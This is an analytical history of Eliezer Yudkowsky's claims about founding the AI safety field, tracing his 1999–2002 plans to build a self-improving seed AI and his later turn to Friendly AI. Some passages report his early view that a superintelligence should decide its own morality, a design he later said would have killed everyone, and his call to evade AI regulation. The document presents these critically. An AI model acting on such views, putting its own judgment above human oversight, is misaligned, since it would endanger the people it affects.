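# Eliezer Yudkowsky's claims about his own role in creating the AI safety field

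## The founder, the institute and the claims at issue

Eliezer Yudkowsky (born 11 September 1979) is an American writer and researcher on artificial intelligence. He is best known for arguing that a machine far more intelligent than people would probably kill everyone unless its makers first solve very hard problems. He left school before high school because of ill health, never went to college, and taught himself about AI. He has always worked outside universities, and his website asks people not to call him "Dr." because he has no doctorate. In 2000 he and two others founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small nonprofit funded by donations. He still works for its successor, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

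AI safety is the study of how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. Companies, universities and governments now pay people to do it. Most AI scientists ignored the subject when Yudkowsky started. He, his collaborators and his critics have since said a lot about his part in changing that, and they do not always agree.

### Terms and dates

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means a machine that can do most of the intellectual work people can do. Around 2000, Yudkowsky expected to reach AGI, and go well beyond it, through a "seed AI". In *The Plan to Singularity* (1999), he described a seed AI as one that starts out less intelligent than a human but can redesign itself to become more intelligent, then use the added intelligence in the next redesign, until it overtakes its makers. He and his friends called the arrival of smarter-than-human intelligence the Singularity, and people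 working to bring it about Singularitarians. The idea of a self-improving machine predates him, and on his website he credits the statistician I. J. Good with the term "intelligence explosion" for what happens when an AI becomes good enough at rewriting itself.

Yudkowsky coined the term "Friendly AI" for a superintelligent AI whose design makes it benevolent and keeps it so. In a notice to supporters, *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, he described the research topic as "goal architectures for benevolence", meaning the design of the part of the system that determines its goals. Keeping the AI benevolent is the hard part, because a seed AI repeatedly rewrites itself and its benevolent goals have to stay intact through every rewrite. Most people in the field now speak of alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what its makers intend. Alignment covers much of what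 Friendly AI covered, but it applies equally to systems that are not superintelligent and never modify their own code. Coining "Friendly AI" therefore does not automatically give Yudkowsky credit for everything now studied as alignment.

Most of the dates below come from Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, an online chronology with a reference for nearly every entry.

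| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Spring 1999 | Yudkowsky opens the Singularitarian mailing list |
| 6 February 2000 | First message on SL4 ("Shock Level Four"), a mailing list about superintelligent AI and threats to human survival |
| July 2000 | Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins found the Singularity Institute |
| February 2005 | The institute moves from Atlanta to California |
| February 2009 | Yudkowsky starts LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and AI |
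| 30 January 2013 | The institute renames itself MIRI |
| June 2022 | Yudkowsky posts "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities", 43 numbered reasons to expect AGI to kill everyone |
| 16 September 2025 | Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, publish the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* |

Sources disagree about who founded the institute in July 2000 and on which day. *Yudkowsky* (2005), a blog's copy of the Wikipedia article on the institute, gives the date as 22 July and names Yudkowsky and the internet entrepreneur Brian Atkins, who had met on a mailing list for futurists called Extropians. Wikipedia's *Singularity Institute* (2011) adds Sabine Atkins as a founder. Timelines also lists all three, but gives the date as 27 July. EA Forum's *Eliezer Yudkowsky* calls him a "co-founder", while some other recent biographies call him the founder and the Atkinses the funders. None of this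 wording is Yudkowsky's own, so a fair account of his claims has to leave out the credit that others have given him or taken away.

According to the same 2005 article, Tyler Emerson, who became executive director in March 2004, was the institute's second full-time employee. Michael Wilson, a British software engineer, became its second official researcher that June. Volunteers had helped before then, but for almost four years Yudkowsky was the only official researcher. If he had written in 2003 that he was doing the institute's research alone, that would have been accurate as a description of its paid staff, but it would not have meant that he was the only person in the world doing such research.

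### Five claims that are easy to confuse

The phrase "claims to have created AI safety", which people sometimes use to sum up the whole dispute about Yudkowsky, covers at least five claims, and he could have made some of them without the others. An invented case makes them easier to tell apart. A linguist, Ana, is recording the last speakers of a dying language.

- A priority claim is a claim to have seen or said something first. Ana makes one if she says, "I was warning that this language would die out before anybody else was."
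- An authorship claim is a claim to have invented a field's main ideas: "The notation that everyone uses for its vowels is mine."
- A sole-effort claim is a claim that nobody else is working on the problem: "There is no one else out here with a recorder."
- A unique-ability claim is a claim that nobody else could do the work: "No one else has the ear for it."
- An irreplaceability claim is a claim that the work would not get done without the speaker: "If I go home, the language goes unrecorded."

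The question is which claims Yudkowsky has made about his role in creating the AI safety field, when he made them, and what other people who were there say about the same events.

Each claim about Ana can be true while related claims are false. She may have raised the alarm first and then taken a job in a bank. She may be the only person recording because the funding body could pay for only one ticket, while a dozen equally good linguists stayed at home. If some of them stayed at home because Ana was already in the field, one of them would go if she left, so she is the only person trying but is not irreplaceable. If none of the dozen would come at any price, Ana is irreplaceable, even though her ear for the language is no better than theirs.

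Being the only person able to do something comes close to implying that you are irreplaceable, but does not establish it. Even if only Ana can do the work now, a student might learn the skill before the last speaker dies, depending on how long the training takes and how much time is left. For AI, the deadline is the day somebody builds an AGI, and nobody knew in 2000 when that would be. Anyone who argues from "only I can do this now" to "it will not happen without me" therefore needs a view about timing as well as talent.

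In March 1999, a correspondent named Lee Daniel Crocker joked about lists of sane persons and dangerous persons. Yudkowsky (1999) replied in *Re: Yudkowsky's AI (again)* that there was no reason to trust "us" less for having "figured this out ahead of the crowd". He was claiming priority for himself and Crocker, but only on a fairly narrow point about not doing anything irrevocable without the guidance of a superintelligence, which is far from claiming to have founded a field.

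Another early message, Yudkowsky's *NOW: What needs doing*, proposes a foundation that would turn his AI design into working code. He is the first person it would hire, but the item reads "me (and/or a few other competents)", and the parenthesis rules out a claim that only he could do the work. As the institute's research fellow, Yudkowsky wrote in *Re: Eugene's nuclear threat* that he was trying to be the first to build an AI. He was describing an ambition, since in the same message he worried about the competence of "whoever builds the first AI" and so must have thought it might be someone else.

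### How to test a person's account of himself

People tend to remember the past in ways that fit how things turned out. Someone writing a message in 2000 did not yet know the outcome, so when a record from the time conflicts with a later recollection, the record should normally take precedence, though not always, because records contain mistakes too.

Timelines puts the launch of the Singularitarian list on 11 March 1999. The list's charter, which Yudkowsky wrote, also gives "Sunday, March 11th, 1999", but 11 March 1999 was a Thursday. When Yudkowsky announced the list on 5 April, in *LIST: Singularitarians* (1999), he asked people not to post before the official launch on 11 April, which was a Sunday. On 9 April, in *Singularitarians policy* (1999), he was still promising to raise a question with the members after the launch. So the list opened in April, and the charter's "March" is almost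 certainly a slip that later writers copied in good faith. The month itself matters little, but if the founder could get it wrong in writing a week beforehand, it is risky to rely too heavily on a single document or on anyone's memory a decade later.

Records are also better at refuting some claims than at confirming them. One earlier document refutes "I was first", and one other researcher refutes "nobody else is working on this", but no number of documents can prove that there was no such person. The counterexample does have to match the claim, though. On 12 March 2000, four months before the institute existed, a member of SL4 posted a *Washington Post* article about Bill Joy, co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems; the text survives in a reply by Greg A (2000). Joy warned that new technologies, including robots more intelligent than people, might cause something like human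 extinction within two generations. His warning would refute Yudkowsky if he had claimed to be the first person to warn the public that technology might cause human extinction, but it does not refute a claim to have been first to ask how an AI's goals should be designed. As the *Post* reported it, Joy feared things that copy themselves and lone individuals who let them loose, and he had no real answer when the reporter asked how he would prevent this.

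Bill Hibbard is a closer match. By December 2002 he was arguing on SL4 that the key to human safety lay in controlling the values that drive learning in superintelligent machines, and he had a book on the subject. In *Re: FAI and SSSM*, Yudkowsky (2002) replied by objecting to the word "machines". So at least one other person was working on recognisably the same problem, and Yudkowsky knew it. A claim that he was the only one working on it in that period can be defended only in a narrower form, such as that nobody else was working on it full time, or that nobody else was working on it properly. The first of these can be checked, but the second depends on Yudkowsky's own opinion of what counts as proper work and is partly a claim about ability.

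The witnesses all have interests, too. Yudkowsky's standing rises with the importance of his role. The institute needed gifts, and donors like to hear that their money buys something they could not get elsewhere. According to Wikipedia, a fund drive that ended in February 2006 brought in $200,000, with the investor Peter Thiel matching the first $100,000. Colleagues saw the daily work but share in the credit for it. Ben Goertzel, who according to Timelines became the institute's director of research in 2007 and stepped down in 2010, knew the institute from inside, but he was leading his own AI project there, OpenCog, which the institute later gave less weight. Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell explained in 2012 why GiveWell would not recommend the institute, but he was answering a question about where to send money, and one can think a man's ideas important and still decline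 to fund his employer. These interests don't make anyone a liar, but they do mean that testimony is most valuable when it goes against the witness's interests, as when a rival concedes a point or a founder disclaims credit.

Yudkowsky's disclaimers count as much as his bold claims. He approved members of the Singularitarian list one by one, but he also wrote in its charter, "I, as a Singularitarian, have no authority over other Singularitarians." Quoting only the admissions policy or only the disclaimer misrepresents him. His emails of the time carried a standing notice that he was not telling readers everything he thought he knew, which is a good reason not to infer much from what he left unsaid.

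In a much broader disclaimer on his website, Yudkowsky tells visitors to treat anything from 2001 or earlier as the work of "a different person" who shares his name but not his opinions. It would be unfair to present a plan from 1999 as his current view, but the disclaimer doesn't change what he claimed then. It makes sense to date every claim and count any later retraction as part of the evidence.

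The claim "Nobody else is working on this" can be a boast or a complaint. It sounds like self-praise in an appeal for funds, but it is a reproach when said to scientists who could be working on the problem, and the speaker might be delighted to be wrong. The same facts would make it true in both settings, so a reader can check it against the record without guessing at the speaker's pride. "Nobody else *will* work on this" is a forecast. Documents from the time can show whether it was reasonable, but only later events can show whether it was right. Even those events need careful reading, because a prominent enough warning may itself prompt others to start working on the problem.

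## The mission statements of 1999 and 2000

In November 1996 some members of the Extropians list discussed contacting a person who had praised nanotechnology in an interview with *Fortune* magazine, but nobody did. In *Nanotechnology*, Yudkowsky (1996) wrote the letter himself, at seventeen, and explained that he was "taking matters into my own hands" because the others apparently never did anything. He was claiming to be the only one who acted, which was harmless because the claim concerned only a letter. By 2000 he was writing in a similar tone about the survival of the human race, and his statements need careful reading to establish how much of that work he was claiming for himself.

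### The charter of the Singularitarian list

Yudkowsky was nineteen when he wrote the charter of the Singularitarian list, dated 4 April 1999. The list was his answer to three complaints about Extropians: the members talked too little about what to do now, none of them had the resources to do it, and too many of the posts were poor. He wanted to bring enthusiasts with ideas and no money together with internet tycoons, so that they could reach the Singularity "as fast as possible". He thought the movement had too many brains relative to its money, and he was prepared to relax the entry standards for any interested millionaire.

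None of the five kinds of claim appears in the charter. Its stated reason for the mailing list is the members' common interest in "the success of each other's efforts", and one of the sample posts Yudkowsky suggested was a set of comments on Webmind, another company's AI project. He described his approval of new members as only "the job of guessing" who was a Singularitarian.

He also barred members from discussing philosophy, ethics, morality, or whether a future was desirable in principle, although anyone opposing a specific proposal could briefly cite an ethical principle. He wrote that such questions were legitimate but belonged on the Extropians list. A forum for AI safety could not have excluded them, because much of AI safety consists of asking which superintelligences would be good to have.

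### The Plan to Singularity

Yudkowsky opened *The Plan to Singularity* to the public on 1 January 2000. His announcement that day, *SITE: The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000), gave 2010 as the target date, provided that work started soon. In the Plan itself, he wrote that 2005 would be preferable.

Yudkowsky called the Plan an "interventionist timeline", meaning that it described how to change the future and did not project its course. He wrote that 2010 was the probable deadline, not the most likely date. He also wrote that nobody could count on finishing by 2005 or on being able to delay until 2020.

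Yudkowsky's deadline for creating an AI was the arrival of nanotechnology, the hoped-for ability to build machines and materials atom by atom. He thought it was the technology most likely to wipe out the human race, through war. "To win, we need to create an AI," he wrote, and to avoid losing, "we need to outrace nanotechnology." He believed a powerful enough superintelligence could prevent the catastrophe, so it had to arrive first.

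He proposed to get there in stages. Volunteers would develop a programming language called Flare and an AI architecture called Aicore in the open, as volunteers had developed Linux. The early AI would serve as a programmer's tool that found bugs and cut the cost of software. Companies would adopt it to save money, and the industry that grew up around it would advance the technology much faster than one team could. The seed AI would come out of this work and might run on rented supercomputers. A nonprofit, the Singularity Institute, would fund the first prototype and the final project. He expected it to begin with one or two full-time developers and to grow to a couple of dozen people once it found a major sponsor.

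In the boldest sentence of the introduction, Yudkowsky calls the Plan the "very first attempt to sketch a complete path to Singularity" and adds that "it has no competition". He was claiming that his plan was the first of its kind and the only one. Other people had forecast superintelligent machines, but that does not contradict him, because they had not offered plans for building them. To refute him, a critic would need an earlier document that set out the steps from existing technology to superintelligence. He did acknowledge what others had built, naming Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat, as the best existing example of a seed AI. He also asked anyone reading long after 2000 to "appreciate the historical context", which suggests that he expected competitors to appear.

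In the same introduction he vowed to spend his life making the Plan real. The vow implied nothing about anyone else, and in the next sentence he invited readers to join the list. He also wrote that he guaranteed "no perfection" and claimed "no authority", and that he only believed publishing the document was better than not publishing it.

Yudkowsky claimed more in two less familiar passages. In a discussion of software patents, he claimed authorship of ideas about AI design. He said that he had given away the ideas in *Coding a Transhuman AI*, his design for a seed AI, and asked everyone who built on "my ideas" to give theirs away in return. He also expected that if the effort to create an industry succeeded, "we'll be at the center from start to finish" and would choose the industry's direction. "We" here means the Singularitarian side of the project, and he warned elsewhere in the Plan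 that influence over an open-source project should not be confused with control of it.

Yudkowsky's argument for creating an industry also counts against the idea that he could build a true mind by himself. He wrote that a true mind was too complex for any one project with realistic funding, and that a group that tried to "go it alone" would use up its resources on a few simple algorithms and rudimentary tools. He withdrew much of this after the institute opened in July 2000. In a note at the head of the Plan, he explained that a better understanding of seed AI might allow a private research team to succeed with fewer resources, and that the industry might be unnecessary. A smaller project would give each member a larger share in it, and this one was based on Yudkowsky's theory.

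### The Singularitarian Principles

*The Singularitarian Principles* (Yudkowsky, 2000), the other document dated 1 January 2000, is a statement of what Singularitarians believe. Yudkowsky began by saying that "Singularitarian" already had a definition, which "was not mine", and which covered anyone who advocated the idea that technology would cause a singularity. He changed it so that a Singularitarian had to act to bring one about.

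He wrote that he still liked to think of himself as "on track to heal this planet" by solving, literally, all the problems of the world. He listed child abuse, poverty, torture and old age, among others, and said he was working to stop all of it permanently. As a statement about his role, this fits none of the five categories, because it doesn't rule out others being on track too. Within a paragraph he switched from "I" to "we", and he insisted that it could never be a promise.

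One of the principles, Globalism, goes directly against a claim to be irreplaceable. Yudkowsky wrote that the community had no place for someone who would accept only her own AI as a success, because members were united by the fact that "your success counts as my success". By that rule, he would have succeeded even if a stranger had built the superintelligence first. Another principle, Independence, requires the last surviving Singularitarian to carry on if all the others die in a "tragic trucking accident". Yudkowsky gave no hint that he expected to be that survivor.

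The Principles contain some worry about AI itself. Yudkowsky wrote that superintelligences might have no particular reason to be fond of humanity, in which case people would get "broken up into spare atoms". But he revised the document on 19 April 2001, and a few lines after this passage he refers to "the invention of Friendly AI", so some or all of the passage may have been written more than a year after the date on the title page. It therefore isn't reliable evidence of what he thought in January 2000.

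Yudkowsky thought humanity's best chance of survival was to create the Singularity as fast as possible. He also considered a hypothetical case in which everyone knew that any superintelligence would exterminate humanity. Even then, he thought, creating one might be a goal that all of humanity could share, because dying in the creation of something better seemed less pointless than dying of old age or in a nanotechnological war. He found this prospect much less attractive than the utopia he hoped for, but someone whose purpose was to keep people safe from AI would have treated it as the disaster to prevent.

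### "The only one who can make the effort"

Yudkowsky made his strongest claim of the period on an autobiographical page in 2000. He wrote that he thought he could save the world, partly because nobody else was trying to, but also because "I'm the only one who can make the effort". Critics took up the sentence in 2010. It now circulates without the rest of the page, and the reasoning usually given for it comes from a later reader's summary.

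In this sentence, Yudkowsky claimed both that he alone was trying and that he alone was able to. He presented the claim about ability as the more important.

According to the later reader, Yudkowsky based it on his high scores on the SAT, the American college admissions test, and on the effort he had put into studying AI. In an exchange about his age in August 1999, he mentioned that he had taken the SAT in 1991, when he was eleven; most people take it at the end of high school. He thought his talent and study together could make the difference between "cracking the problem of intelligence" in five years and in twenty-five.

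This reasoning contradicts part of the sentence. If the problem would take twenty-five years without him, other people can solve it, but late. Nanotechnology would make the delay fatal. Counting from 2000, the problem would be solved in 2005 with him and in 2025 without him, and the Plan's deadline of 2010 falls between those dates. On those assumptions, the world survives only with his help, so this is also a claim that he is irreplaceable, though one that depends entirely on the dates.

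The assumptions are weak. A high score at eleven is good evidence of unusual ability, but plenty of people who study AI seriously have high scores, and nobody in 2000 knew which abilities the problem required, because nobody had solved it. The reader's summary does not explain where the twenty years that one person was supposed to save came from. The nanotechnological war also did not happen, so the rest of the world would have had enough time even if it had needed until 2025.

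The summary may omit qualifications that appear on the full page, since Yudkowsky seldom made a large claim in these years without a disclaimer nearby. But a minor qualification would not cancel the word "only".

### "We're here to build the superintelligence"

His posts to the Extropians list that year are shorter and blunter. On 18 May he announced a new version of his design for a seed AI. In *SITE: Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a*, Yudkowsky (2000) wrote, "The theory of general intelligence has arrived," and added that the published part was only the beginning. This is a very large claim of authorship, but it is about knowing how to build a mind, and he said nothing there about how to keep one from doing harm.

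In September, when the institute was about two months old, the transhumanist writer Natasha Vita-More asked whether its purpose was to study the Singularity and work out how people could cope with rapidly improving machines, or to practise a kind of faith. "Neither," replied Yudkowsky (2000). "We're here to build the superintelligence." The first option, which he publicly rejected as the institute's purpose, is a fair description of what people now call AI safety. He added that building superintelligence was known to be significantly more promising than any other available course of action. This is a very confident claim about the project, but it leaves open who should carry it out.

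Another subscriber joked that believers in the Singularity should call themselves "Eliezerarians". Yudkowsky answered, "This is not a cult," and said he had no authority over any other Singularitarian or any other living thing. When a critic dismissed his proposals as hot air, Yudkowsky replied that he might consider his own AI work superior to the critic's, but that neither had a duty to convince the other.

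These denials of authority don't contradict the autobiographical sentence. Yudkowsky denied, repeatedly and in strong terms, that other people should take orders from him, but he could have believed that and still thought nobody else could do the work. The passage about counting other people's success as his own comes closest to denying that he was indispensable. Even that passage concerns what he would welcome, and he could have welcomed a rival's success while thinking it impossible.

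Yudkowsky does not claim to found a field of AI safety in any of these texts. He worried about human extinction from the start, but he saw nanotechnology as the main threat and AI as the remedy. In the Plan, the seed AI improves itself until it "can decide what to do next", and he trusted it to decide well. He wanted Singularitarians to be prepared to oppose attempts to regulate AI development, and to evade the regulations if they passed. He thought some laws might force the open-source project to move to Australia or, if necessary, China. In the Principles, he objected to regulating nanotechnology partly because he expected a law on it to lay the groundwork for a law on AI. The 2000 page is not proof that he claims to have created AI safety, because what he claimed there was that only he could build a superintelligence in time.

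### Whether the early texts still count

The disclaimer on Yudkowsky's website attributes everything from 2001 or earlier to "a different person", which covers all of these documents, including the April 2001 revisions. He introduces the disclaimer by explaining that his parents were early adopters and that he has been online since a rather young age. In *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age*, Yudkowsky and Ruby place the change in his thinking between roughly 2000 and 2003. In *PS*, Yudkowsky (1999) told the Extropians that his father had never read his web pages and was already convinced that they were "just youthful folly".

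Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, thought the early texts were still informative. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (Garfinkel 2022) responded to Yudkowsky's recent statements that AI was virtually certain to kill everyone. Garfinkel granted that Yudkowsky had probably spent more time thinking about the risk than anyone else, and that Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom were the people most responsible for developing and popularising the concern. But he advised readers to defer to Yudkowsky's estimates no more than to those of anyone else who was smart and had thought about the subject for a long time. He argued that Yudkowsky's forecasting record was "at best fairly mixed" and showed a tendency to hold dramatic views too confidently.

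Two of his six examples come from the years of the mission statements. In an essay last updated in 1999, Yudkowsky guessed that nanotechnology would arrive "no later than 2010", and he considered its deliberate misuse virtually certain. In 2001 he apparently believed that his small team could develop an AI that would surpass human level between 2005 and 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010". These were forecasts, unlike the target date in the Plan, and they were wrong.

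Garfinkel admitted that it might be unfair to bring up something Yudkowsky wrote at about twenty. He did so because the old belief looked so much like the new one. Both times, Yudkowsky was far more confident than most people that an emerging technology would soon bring doom. Garfinkel added that Yudkowsky had thought hard about nanotechnology, that it was unclear when he had dropped the belief, and that twenty did not seem all that young. He called his examples cherry-picked and estimated a roughly 50% chance that he would later want to correct something in the post.

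Yudkowsky's date for nanotechnology is slightly weaker evidence for Garfinkel's point than it looks. It was only three years earlier than 2013, which the same essay gives as Yudkowsky's understanding of the current estimate by K. Eric Drexler, a leading enthusiast and the engineer who had popularised nanotechnology. Yudkowsky's near-certainty that disaster would follow is better evidence.

A researcher commenting as Richard thought the advice plainly wrong. He argued that most people with cleaner records had them because they had never made a big claim, and that for anyone breaking new ground "a mixed track record is the price of entry". He added that hindsight made it hard to appreciate how much worse other people would have been at inventing the arguments for AI risk. Garfinkel replied that he did not dispute that Yudkowsky was an unusually innovative thinker, but that whether his probabilities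 deserved unusual weight was a separate question. The AI risk community already took the danger seriously, he said, so it needed to know whether the risk was nearer 5% or 99%.

Richard doubted that the exact probability would change many decisions. He would correct for Yudkowsky's overconfidence and still give considerable weight to his general outlook. Another commenter replied with the example of preventing engineered pandemics. If AI has a 99.99% chance of killing everyone, the value of this work falls by a factor of ten thousand, because preventing a pandemic makes a lasting difference in only one future out of ten thousand. If the chance is below 50%, the value falls by less than half. The commenter had heard the 99.99% figure second-hand, but the arithmetic shows why someone deciding where to send money would care how well calibrated Yudkowsky is.

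One reader also objected that Garfinkel had used predictions Yudkowsky made more than twenty years earlier and had explicitly disowned, and had then complained that Yudkowsky never acknowledged his mixed record. Garfinkel had partly answered this in the post. He thought that Yudkowsky, in writing about his early mistakes, had discussed why he took so long to worry about AI and had criticized his plans to build AGI mainly for neglecting alignment, but had not explained why he had been so sure about the dates. Garfinkel has a point. Yudkowsky no longer has to defend opinions he has disowned, but readers still don't know whether he has changed the habits that led him to them.

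Commenters also argued about how much credit Yudkowsky deserved. One who had followed his work since about 2003 credited him with creating the AI safety field as it now exists. Another pointed to a December 1998 exchange on the Extropians list in which Yudkowsky argued for letting a superintelligent AI choose its own morality, and Bostrom replied that an AI could be highly intelligent without being motivated to act morally. If that account is right, Yudkowsky got one of the basic ideas of AI safety from Bostrom a few months before writing the charter.

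After the discussion, Garfinkel published reflections on what he had got right and wrong. He accepted that he had not given enough support for his main conclusion, about how far to defer to Yudkowsky. He thought he should have either defended it properly or presented the post only as some evidence about Yudkowsky's reliability. He also regretted not explaining how he had chosen the examples. He had read through old papers and mailing lists years earlier and used the cases that came to mind first, so a more careful search might well have turned up better forecasts.

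He stood by the nanotechnology example and rejected some readers' comparison of it to digging up a bad high-school essay. He argued that very few people that age decide that a new technology will probably kill everyone within a decade, found an organisation, give years of their working lives to it, and "talk about how they're the only person alive who can stop it". He added that the early work was impressive in some ways, since it showed far more originality and initiative than most young people have. The quoted words refer to the unique-ability claim of 2000, which he used as evidence about Yudkowsky's judgement. It is fair evidence for that purpose, though old.

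## The turn from building AI to making it safe

By the end of 2002, Yudkowsky had stopped trying to build a superintelligence as fast as possible. He still meant to build one, but not until he knew how to make it benevolent. He described the change in September 2008, in a series of posts on the blog Overcoming Bias. He treats his former selves there as separate characters, named by year, and is hard on all of them. "Eliezer1997" makes the mistake, "Eliezer2000" has the first doubt, and "Eliezer2002" finally concedes.

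### Yudkowsky's version

In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* (2008), Yudkowsky reconstructs the argument that convinced him in 1997 that building a superintelligence was the right thing to do. It relies on expected utility, which is the sum of the values of an action's possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. If life has a meaning with probability p, and an action is worth V in that case and zero otherwise, then the action's expected utility is p × V. The possibility that life is meaningless therefore never affects which action comes out best, and Yudkowsky concluded that he could act as if life certainly had a meaning. He reasoned that because philosophers had failed to find that meaning in 2,500 years, somebody had to build a machine intelligent enough to find it.

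The argument included a reply to the objection that the machine would wipe out humanity. Either wiping out humanity was right, in which case nobody should object, or nothing was right or wrong, in which case the objection had no force. In 2008, Yudkowsky identified an assumption he had made without noticing, that a reason able to move any possible mind must be the same thing as what people mean by "right". Without that assumption, a machine could reason flawlessly, find nothing that people would call right, and still kill them.

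Yudkowsky's first doubt concerned a possibility he had discarded, that life is meaningless. In *That Tiny Note of Discord* (2008), he recalls wondering in 2000 whether some people would prefer that an AI not kill them even then. He could dismiss this by arguing that if nothing is right, respecting people's preferences isn't right either. But people with that preference would have a reason to oppose his project and support a different one, and he thought he had proved that nobody could have such a reason. He also thought of Brian Atkins, who was funding the institute and would probably prefer to stay alive regardless. Atkins was helping him out of altruism, and Yudkowsky felt he owed him a project that was what Atkins believed it to be.

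So he started work on a fallback morality that programmers could write into the AI in case it failed to find one for itself. He thought he was fixing a minor flaw. Looking back, he gives his reasons no credit and says the work itself mattered. He was thinking for the first time about how to put a morality into a machine, and he got better at it with practice.

He kept the rest of the plan through 2001. He allowed a 10% chance that he had been wrong, then 20%, and never had to admit a large mistake all at once. The institute still planned to start coding as soon as it had enough money.

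Yudkowsky writes in *My Naturalistic Awakening* (2008) that a science-fiction story he never finished finally changed his mind. He had been comparing natural selection with human intelligence for a paper, and with only two examples he had seen a contrast between them. The story gave him a third, an imaginary device with no mind and no ancestry that forced events towards a fixed outcome. He asked what all three had in common and came up with the idea of an "optimization process", meaning anything that squeezes the future into a narrow range of possibilities.

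On this view, intelligence is the ability to steer toward outcomes, and its makers can direct it toward any outcome through its utility function, the rule that scores outcomes. Such a system would not look for the meaning of life unless someone built it to. Yudkowsky later concluded that his 1997 design would have killed everyone for nothing. It would have turned everything within its reach into general-purpose tools, such as computers with no programs to run, presumably because it would have kept preparing for a purpose it hadn't found.

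Readers of the post disagreed about how much Yudkowsky had discovered. The AI researcher Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, could not see "what the big deal is", and suggested that this was because he had always thought about AI in terms of equations and algorithms. If so, some people in the field never had the confusion that Yudkowsky had overcome.

A commenter called Roko objected that not every mind is an optimization process. He gave the example of a program that alternates between outputting A and B forever. Scoring A and B as separate states can't explain this behaviour, because a program that preferred one of them would stay there. Someone replied that you could give the top score to the whole alternating history. Roko answered that with this freedom you can call anything a utility maximizer, which makes the term uninformative. Yudkowsky agreed that humans are not maximizers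 of this kind but stood by the insight. I think he was justified, at least about the part that frightened him, which required only that somebody could build a powerful machine that worked this way.

In Yudkowsky's account, Emil Gilliam is the only person who raised the right objection. After Yudkowsky put a draft of the paper online in 2002, Gilliam pointed out that Yudkowsky's picture of an AI looked a lot like his picture of a human mind. Yudkowsky replied that engineers could probably never build a completely alien mind, because they wouldn't understand what they were building. In 2008 he called this reply an excuse and said he no longer knew whether he had invented it or read it somewhere.

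In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), Yudkowsky explains how he could fear human extinction for years without fearing AI. He accepted that nanotechnology might kill everyone, but believed that if people survived it, the Singularity would come and be too intelligent to go wrong. Even after he took up Friendly AI, failure did not seem real to him. He compares this to how a teenager who won't wear a seat belt thinks about car crashes.

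He says this belief ended in late 2002, when he saw that he had to say "I'm not ready" and stop preparing to write code. He writes that he knew better than to tell himself "I almost destroyed the world!", which would have been "too prideful" when his opinion of himself ought to have been falling. He also did not accept having no code to run as an excuse, because he had fully intended to write some. He is disclaiming importance in the middle of a confession, which is rather hard to do.

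In the same post, Yudkowsky claims that his effort is the only one of its kind. He challenges doubters to name anyone else who says they intend to build an AGI, can't yet because they don't know some particular thing, and are now trying to find it out. These conditions exclude anyone who studied the danger of AGI without intending to build one, so the claim covers a much smaller group than people working on AI safety.

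### The documents of 2001 and 2002

Yudkowsky warns his readers not to rely on his dates. In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, he says that people who were present had already corrected him once, and that he wasn't sure of the order of events, "let alone what year". He also says he couldn't stand reading his old writing, so he was working largely from memory, six years or more after the events.

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), the main document from the period, Yudkowsky asks whether a new mind would be "benevolent or malevolent, safe or uncaring, helpful or hostile", and sets out at book length the architecture he thought would make it benevolent. He was therefore publishing safety research at least a year before what he describes as his awakening in his posts about 2002.

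The document is less helpful on how worried he was. In the 2008 version, Friendly AI was at this stage something to do just to be sure. In the abstract, he treats the outcome as an open question and doesn't suggest that he is insuring against a remote possibility. But the abstract comes from an edition that carries the institute's later name, MIRI, so he or an editor may have written it long after 2001.

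A reader of *My Naturalistic Awakening* remembered the change happening about a year earlier than Yudkowsky said, and recalled "intense relief" when *Creating Friendly AI* came out. Both dates may be right, since an outsider could see him publish a design in 2001 but couldn't know when he lost faith in the old plan. The reader's relief also means that at least one person following his work had been worried before he was.

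Another reader quoted something Yudkowsky wrote on 9 December 2002, near the time of the awakening. Yudkowsky said he would like research organisations to try to enhance human intelligence, and he offered them his ideas if somebody provided at least a hundred million dollars a year. Nobody was paying for that, and computers kept getting faster, so the institute worked on AI. The reader couldn't tell whether Yudkowsky wrote this before or after he changed his mind. Either way, he was still defending AI as the goal that month. In late 2002 he gave up only his plan to start coding with the knowledge he had.

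In September 2000, Yudkowsky told Natasha Vita-More that the institute's purpose was to build the superintelligence. By his own account, his first doubt came when Atkins was already paying the bills. Accounts of the institute's founding can obscure how late his concern with safety arrived. Edge's *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky*, a short biography on a website for scientists and writers, says he co-founded the institute in 2001 and describes his main concern as Friendly AI, which would lead readers to suppose that he founded it to make AI safe.

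Accounts also differ on Brian Atkins's part in the founding. According to the encyclopedia text of 2005, he and Yudkowsky founded the institute after long discussions. A bracketed note in the Read the Sequences reprint of *That Tiny Note of Discord* calls him the "startup funder", crediting him only with the money. The note also uses the name MIRI, so it can't date from 2008 in its present form. Yudkowsky writes about what Atkins would probably have wanted, but he doesn't report asking him, and the post includes no recollection from either of the Atkinses. It remains unknown whether they pressed for the change, resisted it or heard about it afterwards.

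### The warnings he rejected

People on the Extropians list had been telling Yudkowsky that superintelligence might be dangerous since he was seventeen. On 2 December 1996, he conceded that he could not disprove the existence of Powers (the list's word for superintelligent beings) that ignored ethics. But in his "professional opinion", any Power smart enough to threaten humanity seriously would be "bound by the Meaning of Life". Later that month, a list member wondered how an AI with an IQ of 1600 would find the patience not to start Armageddon. Yudkowsky (1996) dismissed this in *SI* as a failure of imagination. He had a point, since the question assumed that a superintelligent AI would lose its temper with stupid people as an irritable human does.

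Nick Bostrom, then at the London School of Economics, gave a much better warning. His message, which a commenter on Garfinkel's post remembered, survives in the list's archive. On 7 December, Bostrom (1998) agreed with Yudkowsky that a superintelligence could work out what people mean by "good", but denied that this would make it behave well. He argued that people therefore had to define a moral system that placed great value on human survival and give the superintelligence a strong desire to live by it.

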